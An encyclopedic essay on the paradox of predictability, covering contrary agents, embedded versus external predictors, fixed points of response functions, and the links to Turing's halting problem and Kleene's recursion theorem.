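# Whether a predictor can exist in the same world as the agent it predicts

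## What it means for a predictor to be part of the world it predicts

The paradox of predictability is a puzzle about predictors that belong to the world they forecast. In its simplest version, a box with a red lamp and a green lamp receives a forecast of which lamp it will light, then lights the other one. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls such a machine "perfectly mundane", since it only turns one of two inputs into one of two outputs. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, gives the box a green button and a red button, with the wires crossed so that each button lights the bulb of the other colour.

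Suppose a predictor knows everything about the box and has unlimited time and computing power, but must announce its forecast to the box before a lamp lights. If it announces green, the red lamp lights, and if it announces red, the green lamp lights. Knowing more about the wiring wouldn't help, because the wiring is simple and the predictor already understands it. Yet if a bystander enters a forecast by pressing one of the buttons, the same predictor can tell at once which lamp will light. Ismael lists this contrast among the things that need explaining.

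A contrary agent is an agent or device that does the opposite of any prediction it learns about its own action. Even a simple machine can be one. Other terms in the literature are "contrapredictive", "counterpredictive" and "frustrator". Such agents pose a puzzle because of the old idea that physical laws would let anyone who knew the present completely work out the future.

### Deterministic worlds

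A world is deterministic when its laws and its state at one time fix its state at every later time. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) expresses this as a function that takes the state of the universe at a starting time, U₀, to exactly one state at any later time t. The function has to come from the laws. Otherwise every world would count as deterministic, since one can write down a function linking successive states even for a world full of chance events.

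"State" means the state of the whole world. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, gives the example of Mary, who notices a bright blue star one night and decides to stay outside a little longer. The star's light entered the solar system only about a day earlier, so a complete description of the solar system a month before would have left it out. If nothing travels faster than light, a description that determines what Mary does a month later must include everything within a light-month of her. A description that determines the entire future must cover all of space.

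This definition doesn't mention a predictor. For finite agents in the world, Hoefer treats determinism and predictability as logically unconnected. A deterministic world can be too chaotic for its inhabitants to forecast, and parts of an indeterministic world can be highly predictable. By contrast, the philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism through predictability in a 1982 book. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, held that if determinism means predictability in principle, then contrary agents refute it. He preferred to take determinism to mean that people can explain an event after it happens.

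The lamp box bears on this choice of words because it breaks no law of physics. Ismael suggests asking whether Newton's equations of motion allow somebody to build one on a tabletop, and they do. A deterministic world can therefore contain the box, so any explanation of the failed forecast has to be compatible with determinism.

### Inside and outside the world

A predictor is a physical system or program that outputs a statement about an event it has not observed. It can be a person, a weather model or a machine that prints a 0 or a 1 on a slip of paper. The output counts as a statement only by convention, as when people agree that pressing the green button means "the green bulb will light." Without the convention, the predictor's task is to press the green button and get a green light, or press the red one and get a red light, and the box's wiring rules out both. Syrakos concludes that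 the paradox rests on a confusion between meanings and physical events. Ismael agrees that the talk of prediction can drop out, but thinks that a puzzle remains. If the past fixes which bulb will light, and a system inside the world can gather that information and feed it to the box, then the information causes the opposite of the outcome it describes. On both accounts the forecast is itself a physical event, such as a button being pressed or ink being printed on paper.

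An embedded predictor is part of the world it predicts, so its forecasts are events with causes and effects in that world. An external predictor and its forecasts are outside that world. Rummens and Cuypers picture the external predictor as a God-like observer with perfect knowledge of the world's starting state and laws. They leave open whether such an observer would be abstract, spiritual or material.

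The starting state and the laws fix both the embedded predictor's forecast and the action it is about. The external predictor works out the action and forecasts it without changing anything in the world. Suppose that the embedded predictor announces "red" by default whenever its calculations fail to settle. The external predictor can foresee that announcement and the green lamp that follows. The embedded predictor can know all this too, as Rummens and Cuypers point out, but the knowledge doesn't help it, because announcing "green" would bring on the red lamp. It succeeds only if its forecast matches the action, and determinism doesn't guarantee a match even though it fixes both.

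Syrakos calls a predictor external when it stands outside the system under study, even if it reaches in to press a button. Rummens and Cuypers would call that predictor embedded because it presses the button. Their definition is more useful, since the difficulty arises only when the predictor presses the button. Takács argues that an omniscient predictor could not exist even outside the world. The lamp box doesn't support that view, because it has no input for P*, and a device that defied P* without that input would have to do the opposite of what it does.

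### Four claims that the question can mean

Whether a predictor can exist in the same world as the agent it predicts depends on what it must predict and how reliably. It may have to predict everything or only one chosen event, and its forecasts may have to be certain or merely better than chance. Writers often fail to distinguish these cases.

Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every being, and can predict everything. Ismael calls an embedded system with this ability a natural oracle. One failed prediction shows that a system is not a natural oracle, so a single lamp box is enough, provided that the system has to give the box its forecast. How much more the box proves is disputed. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, distinguish the claim that every predictor has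 some agent that can defeat it from the stronger claim that some one agent can defeat every predictor. They accept the weaker claim, which is enough to rule out a natural oracle, and argue that Scriven wanted the stronger one but did not establish it.

Predicting a single event requires much less than predicting everything, and people inside the world do it all the time. For example, the mathematician Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the path of Halley's comet, and predicted that it would next pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. By Laplace's account, observation confirmed the result. Clairaut was part of the world he was predicting, but nothing he wrote could noticeably affect the comet. Scriven remarks, however, that the forecast of a comet's return might one day provoke a successful effort to destroy it.

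Whether one can predict an event also depends on how specifically one describes it. The lamp box makes any forecast of the colour false, but it cannot falsify the forecast that one of its lamps will light. Scriven makes the same point about a contrary person with many options. An observer can be quite confident that the person will not pick a particular one, but forecasts become less informative as confidence in them rises.

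A forecast can be correct and rest on good reasons without being certain, because certainty also requires that the predictor was in a position to rule out error. For an embedded predictor, ruling out error is hard even when nothing reacts to the forecast, since light from some unobserved star may always be on its way. Ismael argues that no embedded system can gather everything it would need. Scriven requires good reasons even for a prediction. If someone correctly guesses "red" about a box with hidden wiring, he refuses to call the guess a prediction, because the guesser has no reason for confidence until a trial period has shown that the guesses beat chance.

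The weakest claim is that a predictor can do better than chance, which means being right more than half the time with two lamps, or more than one time in n with n options. Ordinary knowledge of people is often enough. Scriven grants that observers can predict compulsive or rationally benevolent people even when those people know the prediction. Rummens and Cuypers describe a man who hears a forecast that he will help his neighbour fix a shed, sees no good reason not to, and helps. An agent who wants to avoid being predicted better than chance can choose with a good randomiser, which reduces the predictor's success rate to one in n.

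A predictor that must announce its forecast to the lamp box is wrong every round, whereas tossing a coin would be right about half the time against a box that ignored the forecasts. Forecasting percentages does not necessarily help. If the predictor says that a contrary agent will choose from the first half of its options r per cent of the time, then, as Scriven notes, the agent can choose from that half 100 − r per cent of the time. The only forecast that remains correct under this rule is 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

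Whether a prediction is certain or merely reliable matters a good deal in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle where a player's winnings depend on a forecast of the player's choice. It makes no difference for the lamp box, because the box makes every colour forecast it receives wrong.

### The response function and its fixed points

The response function of an agent is the rule f that gives its action A for each possible prediction P, so that A = f(P). For the lamp box, P and A can each be red or green, with f(red) = green and f(green) = red. A correct forecast requires P = A. Putting f(P) in place of A gives the condition

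P = f(P).

A prediction that satisfies this condition is a fixed point of f, meaning that it is still true after it has had its effect. The lamp box has no fixed point, and trying both colours is enough to prove that its predictor must fail.

With two possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are exactly four ways to wire the box.

| Wiring | Lamp after "red" | Lamp after "green" | Fixed points |
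|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | green | red | none |
| Compliant | red | green | red, green |
| Always red | red | red | red |
| Always green | green | green | green |

Rummens and Cuypers call the compliant wiring a fatalist mechanism. Whichever colour the predictor announces will come true, so it cannot be wrong, but it also cannot use physics to work out which colour to announce. Ismael discusses a similar case, an oracle whose answer makes itself true, and observes that the oracle can give the answer whose consequences it prefers. The forecast does not affect the two constant boxes, so the predictor only has to find out which of them it faces.

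A forecast can influence the action and still be right. Three of the four boxes in the table have at least one fixed point, including one of the two that respond to the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers regard the compliant case as exceptional and expect that equations of the form P = f(P) will generally have no solution. The table does not support that expectation, though counting the possible wirings does not tell us how often each occurs in nature. A correct forecast is impossible only if f(P) differs from P for every value P can take.

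The response function does not depend on a button either. In Scriven's version of the puzzle, the agent uses the predictor's data to work out the forecast for itself, without anyone announcing it, and then does something else. With two options, its response function is the same as the contrary box's.

### History of the problem

In his 1814 essay, Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described. In 1950 Popper argued that a predicting machine, being itself a physical system, cannot fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers find his arguments interesting but not fully convincing. Donald MacKay began a series of papers in 1960 on whether a person could believe a forecast of their own choice. Scriven's paper then made the contrary agent central to the discussion. Patrick Suppes replied to it at a meeting in Columbus, Ohio,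 in May 1963, and his reply was published as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964). Lewis and Richardson responded to Scriven in 1966, and by 1971 Alvin Goldman, I. J. Good, and P. T. Landsberg with D. A. Evans had joined the debate. The debate, most of it in British philosophy, then faded without a clear result. Rummens and Cuypers reopened it with an article printed in 2010, and Richard Holton, Ismael, Victor Gijsbers and others took it up again. In the physics of computation, Seth Lloyd treated a person making a decision as a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and argued that no general method can tell such a machine in advance whether it will reach a decision. Ismael thinks the appeal to computation is unnecessary, because a person who did obtain the forecast could still act against it. She also points to research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,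 where the same issues arise in designing artificial agents that are part of the environment they have to model.

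## How an agent can falsify any prediction it learns

The lamp box makes its predictor fail, but one example doesn't show which features of the situation cause the failure. Rummens and Cuypers isolate these features by reducing the case to a few equations. At time t₁ a predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper. At a later time t₂ an agent, such as a voter in a referendum, takes one of two actions, also numbered 0 and 1. The predictor and the agent belong to a deterministic world whose state at some time before t₁ is U₀.

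Rummens and Cuypers assume that the predictor can measure U₀ with infinite precision and calculate arbitrarily fast, though they accept that no finite physical system could do this. If the predictor still fails, the reason can't be poor instruments or slow computers.

### Three equations for two unknowns

Because the world is deterministic, U₀ fixes both what the predictor writes, P, and what the agent does, A. The laws supply a function for each:

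P = g(U₀)

A = h(U₀)

A correct prediction must also satisfy

P = A.

That makes three equations for two unknowns, so the system is overdetermined. The functions g and h already determine P and A, which leaves nothing to adjust to make the two match. An external predictor avoids this problem because its forecast, P*, is a third unknown that g and h don't determine.

An overdetermined system can still have a solution. If g and h both happen to give 0 for the actual U₀, the prediction is correct. Rummens and Cuypers add two premises to guarantee that the prediction fails.

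The revelation premise is that P reaches the agent before it acts. The contrariness premise is that if P reaches the agent, then A = not-P, where not-0 is 1 and not-1 is 0. Together they give A = not-P, and substituting this into P = A gives

P = not-P.

Neither 0 nor 1 solves this equation. The function h(U₀) has become f(g(U₀)), where f is the lamp box's response function with 0 and 1 in place of the colours.

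The premises have to hold only on the occasion in question, so the agent need not be habitually contrary. Rummens and Cuypers think that people reject revealed predictions under particular conditions. Someone might defy a forecast after learning that the forecaster wants to manipulate them, or that the forecast rests on a social mechanism behind preferences they had thought were their own. The argument applies to the forecasts such a person defies, even if they go along with most others.

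Giving a probability instead of a definite answer doesn't help either. The essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes an imaginary machine that predicts people's next actions with 99 per cent accuracy, and a rebellious test subject called Bob. When Bob sees that the machine has given an action a probability of 50 per cent or more, he doesn't do it, and when he sees a lower probability, he does. The stated probability therefore always misses the outcome by at least 50 percentage points. The machine was 99 per cent accurate when Bob had not seen its forecasts, and that accuracy doesn't carry over to cases where he has.

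### What the predictor can know but cannot write

If the agent always does the opposite of the prediction it reads, no written prediction P can be correct, because P = not-P has no solution. In a deterministic world, something definite must still happen. If the predictor writes 0 by default, the agent does 1. As with the lamp box, the predictor can foresee this but still can't write the right answer.

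A predictor cannot solve the problem by working out its forecast and then reversing it, because the agent acts against the final forecast, however many reversals came before it. Lewis and Richardson report that people often respond to the puzzle by suggesting such a reversal. Ismael suggests trying to predict the output of a short computer program that takes a prediction of its own output and does the opposite. Simulating the program requires knowing its input, which is the prediction one is still trying to make.

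Ismael also gives a version with no delay between prediction and event. Someone asks a would-be oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", and if it displays "yes", the correct answer was "no". Even if the oracle understands this, it has no correct answer to display.

In the default case, the predictor can correctly believe that the agent will do 1 while the slip shows 0. It could write 1 on a second slip and hide it from the agent, and that prediction would be correct. This suggests that keeping a prediction secret is enough to stop the agent from falsifying it.

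### When nobody announces the prediction

Scriven wants to show that an agent can falsify a prediction even if the predictor keeps it secret. In his version of the puzzle, the agent has the predictor's information and enough computing power to work out the prediction before it has to choose.

Scriven calls an agent contrary if it values being unpredicted more than the difference in value between its best and worst options. Suppose the options are worth 10 and 7, and acting unpredictably is worth an extra 4. If the agent works out that the predictor expects it to take the better option, it gets 10 by taking that option and 7 + 4 = 11 by switching, so it switches. A rational agent of this kind will reject whichever option it works out the predictor expects.

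Scriven's proof is by contradiction. He assumes that the shared information correctly implies that the agent will choose a particular option. The agent has the same information and can draw the same conclusion, so it knows what a rational predictor will forecast. It then chooses something else, which contradicts the assumption. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none. True information can't imply a falsehood, so if all the information is true, it implies no prediction, and the predictor has nothing to keep secret.

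Rummens and Cuypers show that this version leads to the same equation, A = not-P. The agent calculates P = g(U₀) itself and does the opposite. No signal has to pass from the slip to the agent, because P and A both depend on U₀. To calculate P, the agent needs information about whatever determines the predictor's forecast, which it can get only if the two have interacted in the past, directly or through intermediaries.

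An agent can falsify a prediction that is hidden from it if it can compute the prediction itself. For example, a forecaster might run a deterministic program on some data to predict which of two actions a customer will take, then seal the result in an envelope. A customer with a copy of the program and the data could run the program, get the same prediction, and do the opposite.

The predictor can still be right if the agent is mistaken about what the predictor knows. If the forecaster has secretly switched to a better program and knows that the customer still uses the old one, the forecaster can run the old program and predict the opposite of its result. Scriven allows for such cases, but adds that using the advantage tends to reveal it, so the predictor should save it for when there is a great deal to gain.

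Scriven's conclusion needs correcting because, as Rummens and Cuypers object, he confuses what the information implies with what the predictor can derive from it. In a deterministic world, complete information about U₀ and the laws implies what the agent will do. In the default case, it implies that the predictor will write 0 and the agent will do 1. But deriving a forecast is a physical process inside the world, and the agent's action depends on the result. The predictor's inability to produce a correct forecast therefore doesn't mean that the facts leave the action undetermined.

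### The objection from ignorance

According to Rummens and Cuypers, Alvin Goldman claimed in a 1968 article that the predictor fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge. They reply that more knowledge would not change the equation P = not-P. Extra facts can help a predictor choose between 0 and 1 when one of them is right, but here both are wrong.

Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* makes the same point with a predictor that has merely guessed the complete state of the world. If the guess is right and the predictor calculates correctly from the true laws, its forecast should be correct, yet a working contrary device would still falsify it. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on how well the predictor can justify its beliefs.

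Goldman's article also contains a more interesting challenge, in which a reader tries to disprove a "book of life" that correctly describes everything he will do. In the passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012), the reader notices that it is 3:21 and believes he has already refuted an entry for 3:19. He checks the book and finds that the entry is for 3:21 and says he is reading that very sentence. He realises that he had misremembered the time of the action he meant to avoid. The clock still shows 3:21, so the entry is correct.

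The story is consistent, so a person in a possible deterministic world can read correct predictions of their own life. But the reader fails to carry out his plan, so the contrariness premise is false of him on that occasion. Rummens and Cuypers point out that every entry he reads must remain true after he reads it, and the laws alone don't ensure this. They call such a book "a quirky exception".

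Ismael compares such cases to stories about a time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather and slips on a banana peel. A single accident is believable, but the book can be right only if something goes wrong every time its reader tries to defy it. If the reader connects the book to a lamp box, the reader's forgetfulness can no longer keep the book true, so either the box breaks down or the book contains a false sentence.

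### The objection from speed

Lewis and Richardson object to Scriven's version, in which the agent has to calculate the forecast. They argue that he relies on a hidden assumption, which they call the Compatibility Premise, that the predictor and the agent can both have enough computing power to finish their calculations, given how much the other has. Even if each can finish against some opponents, they might not both be able to finish against each other.

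The premise can fail, for example, when working through the other side's calculation takes more steps than that side has. If the predictor has x steps and the agent has y, the predictor finishes only if x is greater than y, and the agent finishes only if y is greater than x, so they cannot both finish. If the predictor has 1,000 steps and the agent has 900, the predictor finishes and the agent does not, so the agent never learns what to defy. If the agent had 1,100 steps instead, it could finish, and the predictor could only guess.

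Scriven could reply by giving the agent unlimited time to finish calculating before it chooses. Lewis and Richardson answer that if an agent can be unlimited, so can a predictor. Neither would then stop before it had finished, so if one did finish, the other eventually could too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must therefore calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle.

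In 1971, I. J. Good also connected the puzzle to speed of computation. Rummens and Cuypers reconstruct this line of thought as a race. The predictor secretly forecasts 1, the agent finds out and switches to 0, the predictor changes its forecast to 0, and so on. If each step takes time, the result depends on who is faster, and a fast enough agent can beat any given predictor. If both are infinitely fast, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and the predictor must fall back on its default.

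If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it can always predict correctly by waiting until the agent no longer has time to react. A faster agent forces the predictor to wait until closer to the action, and Rummens and Cuypers doubt that the result still counts as a prediction. They therefore require the predictor to commit to its prediction at t₁, early enough for the agent to respond.

More computing power doesn't help the predictor when the agent receives the slip. Reading a digit and doing the opposite takes very little work, however much calculation went into producing the digit, and the lamp box does it with two wires. Ismael makes the same point in terms of causal order, because the forecast has to pass through the device before the device acts, so the device can still respond to it however fast the predictor is.

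The reply works less well for Scriven's version, because a deadline for the predictor doesn't give the agent the computing power to reproduce the forecast by t₂. Rummens and Cuypers say the two versions have the same structure because both lead to P = not-P, but when the prediction isn't revealed, the equation holds only if the agent finishes its calculation. Lewis and Richardson's objection to Scriven therefore still stands.

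### Whether a contrary agent can exist

Scriven uses an experiment to defend the contrariness premise against the objection that a person would have to do what a forecast said if the forecaster really knew everything about him. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. An omniscient predictor would also have had to say left or right, so the guess had a one in two chance of matching the omniscient forecast. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. Nothing stopped Scriven from turning the other way each time, so he has almost certainly defied a forecast with the same content as the omniscient one.

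The experiment is more elaborate than it needs to be, as Scriven partly admits, because anyone can learn to turn right on hearing "left" and left on hearing "right". Ismael argues that determinism allows this because any physical system that computes a function with two possible values can serve as a contrary device, since swapping 0 and 1 is such a function.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* sets out three claims that can't all be true: one process always predicts correctly, another always defies the prediction it receives, and someone successfully runs the two together. One could keep perfect prediction by supposing that the machine breaks down whenever the researchers try to show Bob its forecast, but there is usually no independent reason to expect this. Denying that Bob can rebel is also implausible when the forecast comes from someone else. In stories about time travel, people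 usually deny that the rebel is possible, since nobody can go back and kill their own grandfather in childhood. In Bob's case, it is more reasonable to deny that the machine always predicts correctly.

Computer science has a well-known argument of the same form. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program itself will halt, and then does the opposite. It would run forever if the prediction was "it halts" and halt if the prediction was "it runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

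Diagonalisation means constructing something that asks a given predictor what it will do and then does something else. In Turing's argument, if the predictor program is possible, so is the program that defies it, because anyone who had the predictor could write the other by adding a few lines. The lamp box is nearly as easy to add to a physical predictor.

### What the argument proves

Dorst identifies three conditions that can't all hold: a perfect predictor makes a forecast about a contrary device, the device receives the forecast as input, and the device does not malfunction. If any one of them fails, the predictor and the device can exist in the same world. Garrett and Joaquin (2021) argue in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox can be resolved without denying that a perfect predictor is possible. They compare the paradox to correctly predicting that you will eat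 eggs tomorrow when hearing the prediction will make you decide against eggs, which is incoherent whatever powers the predictor has.

The contradiction in the breakfast example doesn't depend on determinism, so it can't show that determinism is false. Garrett and Joaquin also describe a being that receives information from the future instead of calculating from laws, and the same contradiction arises when it tells a contrary device what the device will do.

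The argument proves that for every embedded predictor there is a possible situation in which it fails to give a correct prediction. In that situation, a contrary device receives the predictor's output and has enough time to act on it. The predictor can avoid making a false prediction by giving no output, but then it hasn't made a correct one either.

The same simple box will defeat every predictor that must reveal its forecast. If the agent has to work out the forecast itself, the argument establishes only that for every predictor there is some agent that can defeat it, which Lewis and Richardson accept. Scriven's comparison with Gödel's theorem fits this weaker result. Gödel showed that each formal system of a certain kind leaves some formula unprovable, not that a single formula is unprovable in all of them. Scriven likewise says that greater knowledge makes some new predictions possible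 and others impossible.

A contrary agent's actions can still be predicted. An observer can easily get the colour right if the lamp box neither learns the forecast nor copies the calculation behind it. Even when the agent knows several predictors' forecasts, one of them may be right. Scriven notes that an agent with n options can falsify at most n − 1 predictors at once. If one person tells a two-lamp box "red" and another tells it "green", the box can't prove both wrong.

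## Whether the obstacle is knowledge, size, computing power or causal position

Philosophers agree that the lamp box's predictor fails when it must reveal its forecast, but they disagree about why. Some think it knows too little about the world. Others think it is too small to describe itself, or that it is limited by what computers can work out. Rummens and Cuypers attribute the failure to its causal position, because its forecast is one of the causes of the event it is about.

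Ismael's bystander example can be used to test these explanations. The predictor can tell which lamp will light when a bystander presses one of the buttons, but it fails when it has to press the button itself. Its knowledge, memory and speed are the same in both cases, so a good explanation has to account for why it fails only in the second.

### Knowledge of the total state

Ismael argues that determinism gives no reason to expect a perfect predictor inside the world. Only the total state of the world fixes a future event, and she thinks no part of the world can know it.

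For Newtonian physics, she considers everything that has happened up to some time, and an event a fraction of a second later. Newton's equations also allow a world with the same past events plus an extra body whose force prevents the later event. The past events therefore determine the later one only when combined with the premise that nothing else exists. An observer could collect facts forever without learning that this premise is true, because no list of particular facts implies that the list is complete.

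Special relativity makes the gap easier to picture. As in Hoefer's example of Mary and the star, an event depends only on things near enough for their effects to reach it in time. These make up the event's past light cone, which gets wider the further back one looks. Suppose the predictor commits itself at 11:59 and the lamp lights at noon. A year earlier, the region that could affect the lamp was a sphere with a radius of one light-year, and the region that could affect the forecast had a radius one light-minute smaller. Anything in the shell between them could affect the lamp, but the predictor could not have known about it at 11:59. For example, sunlight takes just over eight minutes to reach the Earth, so a solar flare at 11:51 could disturb the box's wiring just after the predictor had committed itself. A later forecast makes the shell thinner, but the shell disappears only when the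 forecast no longer comes before the event.

Ismael thinks relativity rules out the reply that the flare has already happened and the news just hasn't arrived. An event in the shell comes before the forecast in some frames of reference and after it in others, and nothing in the physics makes either order the right one. She concludes that information about the total state is information from the future. On her account, the state of all of space can fix everything that comes later even though no event has a sufficient cause some finite time before it.

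Ismael's argument is strong against a predictor that has to be certain about everything, but it explains the lamp box less well. Garrett and Joaquin reply that the supposed encounter is incoherent whatever the oracle knows, so there is no need to look for a gap in its knowledge. They imagine a being that receives information from the future. It has exactly the information that Ismael thinks an embedded predictor must lack, and the contrary device still proves it wrong. Their reply shows that one can resolve the paradox without settling whether natural oracles are possible.

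Dorst agrees that a logical impossibility doesn't need an explanation, but he would still like one, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. He doubts that Ismael has found it. He imagines a world like John Conway's game of Life, a grid of cells whose next states depend only on their neighbours, with edges labelled "This is the edge of the universe." An inhabitant could tour the whole grid and use the laws to reconstruct its total state at some past moment. Even if the inhabitant can't be sure the labels are true, and so has a true belief that falls short of knowledge, Dorst has already argued that a lucky guess is enough to bring the paradox back. He adds that Ismael's standard would make it impossible to know that there are no gold cubes heavier than 100 million kilograms, since that also depends on what the rest of the universe contains.

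Imprecise measurement does not explain the obstacle any better. Small errors can grow until a forecast becomes useless, but this takes time. Dorst describes a device that lights its green lamp whenever a lever is within a certain range. If the device operates soon enough, a predictor with slightly inaccurate measurements can still predict what the device will do.

The bystander test is also evidence that lack of knowledge isn't the obstacle. When the bystander presses green, the predictor still gets the colour right, even though it doesn't know the total state of the world and a solar flare could upset the wiring in that case too.

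### Whether the predictor must be wrong about the laws

Dorst thinks the predictor is wrong about the laws of nature. He defends Humeanism about laws, the view that laws summarise the whole of a world's history and do not make it happen. The predictor's forecast and the box's response are both part of that history. If the predictor uses a supposed law to make a forecast and the box falsifies the forecast, the supposed law was never a correct summary. Dorst compares this to guessing which melody a pianist is playing when you have to indicate your guess by playing a note on the same piano. If someone has rigged which note stands for which melody, your note changes the melody and makes your guess wrong.

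Dorst acknowledges a drawback of this explanation. If the future already exists, then so do the facts that the laws summarise, and the predictor could guess the laws correctly. He therefore has to combine Humeanism with a view of time on which future events don't yet exist, and such views seem to conflict with relativity.

Dorst tells a story about two colleagues to show why an explanation is worth having. Avi has guessed the laws and the total state of the world at some past time. Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies about a contrary device and to give the device the result. Dorst says that Avi should lose confidence in her guess when she hears of the plan, because if Trey calculates correctly and the device works, her guess must be false. It is strange that Trey's plans for next week should be evidence about the past state of the world.

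It is also possible that Avi is right and Trey's calculation never produces a usable forecast. The calculation has to cover what Trey will tell the device, which depends on the calculation's result. Similarly, in Rummens and Cuypers's default case, the predictor has no false beliefs, but its written forecast is still wrong. Dorst's explanation assumes that a predictor with correct information can always turn it into a correct forecast, but the contrary device prevents this.

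### Size and self-description

To describe the whole world, an embedded predictor has to describe itself as well. Rummens and Cuypers report that two of Popper's three arguments from 1950 depend on this. One is that a predictor can't describe its own describing, and the other is that it can't contain enough information about itself. Suppose the predictor tries to write a complete account of itself in a notebook, including the notebook's contents. Each new entry changes the contents, so the account is always one entry behind.

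Thomas Breuer proved a related result in *The Impossibility of Accurate Self-Measurements* (1995), that an observer can't distinguish all the possible states of a system that contains it. The theorem covers both classical and quantum measurements. An observer measures something by ending up in a state that depends on the state of the thing measured. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* expresses this as a mapping from the states of the measured system to the states of the observer. When the observer is part of the system, its own state is only part of the system's state, so it can't record all the differences between the system's possible states. For example, if a room consists of five switches and the observer is made up of three of them, the room has 2⁵ = 32 possible states and the observer has 2³ = 8. Each state of the observer is therefore compatible with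 four states of the room, which the observer can't tell apart.

The theorem rules out an embedded observer that can identify every possible state of its world, but an embedded observer can still track part of that world. For example, an observer with three switches can have one that always matches a particular switch outside it, if someone has wired the two together. Predicting a lamp only requires information about which of two colours it will show, and a predictor can be far larger than the box it is predicting.

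*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) describes a further regress that arises when a species simulates its own universe. An accurate simulation would contain the same species running its own simulation, and so on. The regress doesn't prevent anyone outside from simulating a universe that only behaves like ours.

Self-description doesn't always lead to a regress, however, because a finite text can contain complete instructions for reproducing itself. Consider this line:

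Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints exactly the same line. The words appear once as an instruction and once as the text it applies to, so the line needs no third copy. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The notebook would avoid the regress if it contained a short rule for reconstructing its own contents.

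The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem extends this trick from printing to anything else a program can do with a text. Let T be any program that takes the text of a program and an input x. The theorem guarantees that there is a program E that gives the same result on x as T gives on E's own text and x:

E(x) = T(E, x).

To prove this, for any program Y, let D(Y) be the program that takes x and runs Y on (Y, x). A program can write the text of D(Y) from the text of Y. Let Q be the program that takes (Y, x), writes out D(Y), and runs T on (D(Y), x). Choose E = D(Q). When E receives x, it runs Q on (Q, x), which runs T on (D(Q), x). Since D(Q) is E, the result is T(E, x), as required.

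A predictor that is a computer program can have a complete copy of its own program. It can also start to simulate itself, but this doesn't give it its own answer early. Suppose it will announce its answer at step 1,000 and tries to find the answer sooner by simulating all 1,000 steps one at a time. The simulation takes at least 1,000 steps and starts after the program does, so it can't finish before the announcement. The simulated program must also start a simulation of itself, as must every copy inside it, so no copy ever reaches the answer.

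Some programs can use a shortcut to forecast their own output. For example, a program whose last instruction is to print 0 whatever has happened before can find that instruction in its own text and correctly forecast a 0. But no fast shortcut works for every program. If one did, the recursion theorem would let us write a program that gets its own text, uses the shortcut to find out what it will print, and prints something else. Self-knowledge is thus at least as useful to a contrary agent as to a predictor, since the agent in Scriven's version needs it to work out the forecast about itself.

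Syrakos makes the stronger claim that no computer can predict its own complete state unless it is idle. Suppose after t seconds a computer has worked out its state at 2t seconds. Its state at 2t includes a prediction of its state at 4t, which includes a prediction for 8t. After one second the computer would therefore have information about its state at 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and so on forever. Syrakos concludes that this is impossible, because a finite memory can't hold infinitely many states and a finite calculation can't produce them.

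Syrakos's point about memory is doubtful. A deterministic computer with N bits of memory and no outside influences has at most 2ᴺ states, so it must eventually repeat itself, and its present state fixes its whole future. A clock that counts from 0 to 59 and starts again isn't idle, yet we can read each position as a forecast of the position ten seconds later, and the forecast will always be right. Syrakos's point about calculation is stronger, since most programs are less regular than a clock and have no obvious shortcut to their future states.

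Size still doesn't explain why the predictor fails on the lamp box. To predict the lamp, the predictor only needs to know which button it will press, not its own complete state. In the default case it does know which button it will press, but knowing this doesn't help.

### Computing power and the halting problem

Victor Gijsbers argues that the paradox comes from the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve in every case. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* outlines a standard short version of the proof.

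Suppose a program H(p, i) always correctly prints 1 if a program p would halt on an input i, and 0 if p would run forever. Another program, M, could then take p, run H(p, p) to test whether p halts on its own text, and do the opposite. Given its own text, m, M runs forever if H(m, m) = 1 and halts if H(m, m) = 0. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

In this proof, H is the predictor and M is a contrary agent that works out the forecast itself. Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* how Gijsbers applies the proof to the physical world. Gijsbers thinks it works even if the predictor isn't embedded in the world and nobody reveals its forecast, as long as the world can run the predictor's procedure. Some system in the world could then run that procedure on itself and do the opposite of the result. Even a disembodied predictor would fail if it used the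 same procedure, and Gijsbers thinks Rummens and Cuypers's external predictor must use a procedure too, since it also has to reason from the starting state and the laws to its forecast.

In his remaining argument, Popper had already used Gödel's theorem to show that a computer can't always foresee whether it will later answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a predictor that gives an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question, and that this message is a physical event that is easy to predict.

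Syrakos's objection to Gijsbers is that the halting problem is about an unlimited span of time, whereas the paradox is about an event at a known, finite time. Running a program for a trillion steps always shows what it does in that time, but it may not show whether the program will ever do a certain thing. Syrakos imagines an immortal man and a perfect simulation of his body, and asks whether the man will ever say the word "abibliophobia". If he hasn't said it after 1,000 simulated years, he might still say it in year 1,001. The question about the lamp box, however, is settled by noon.

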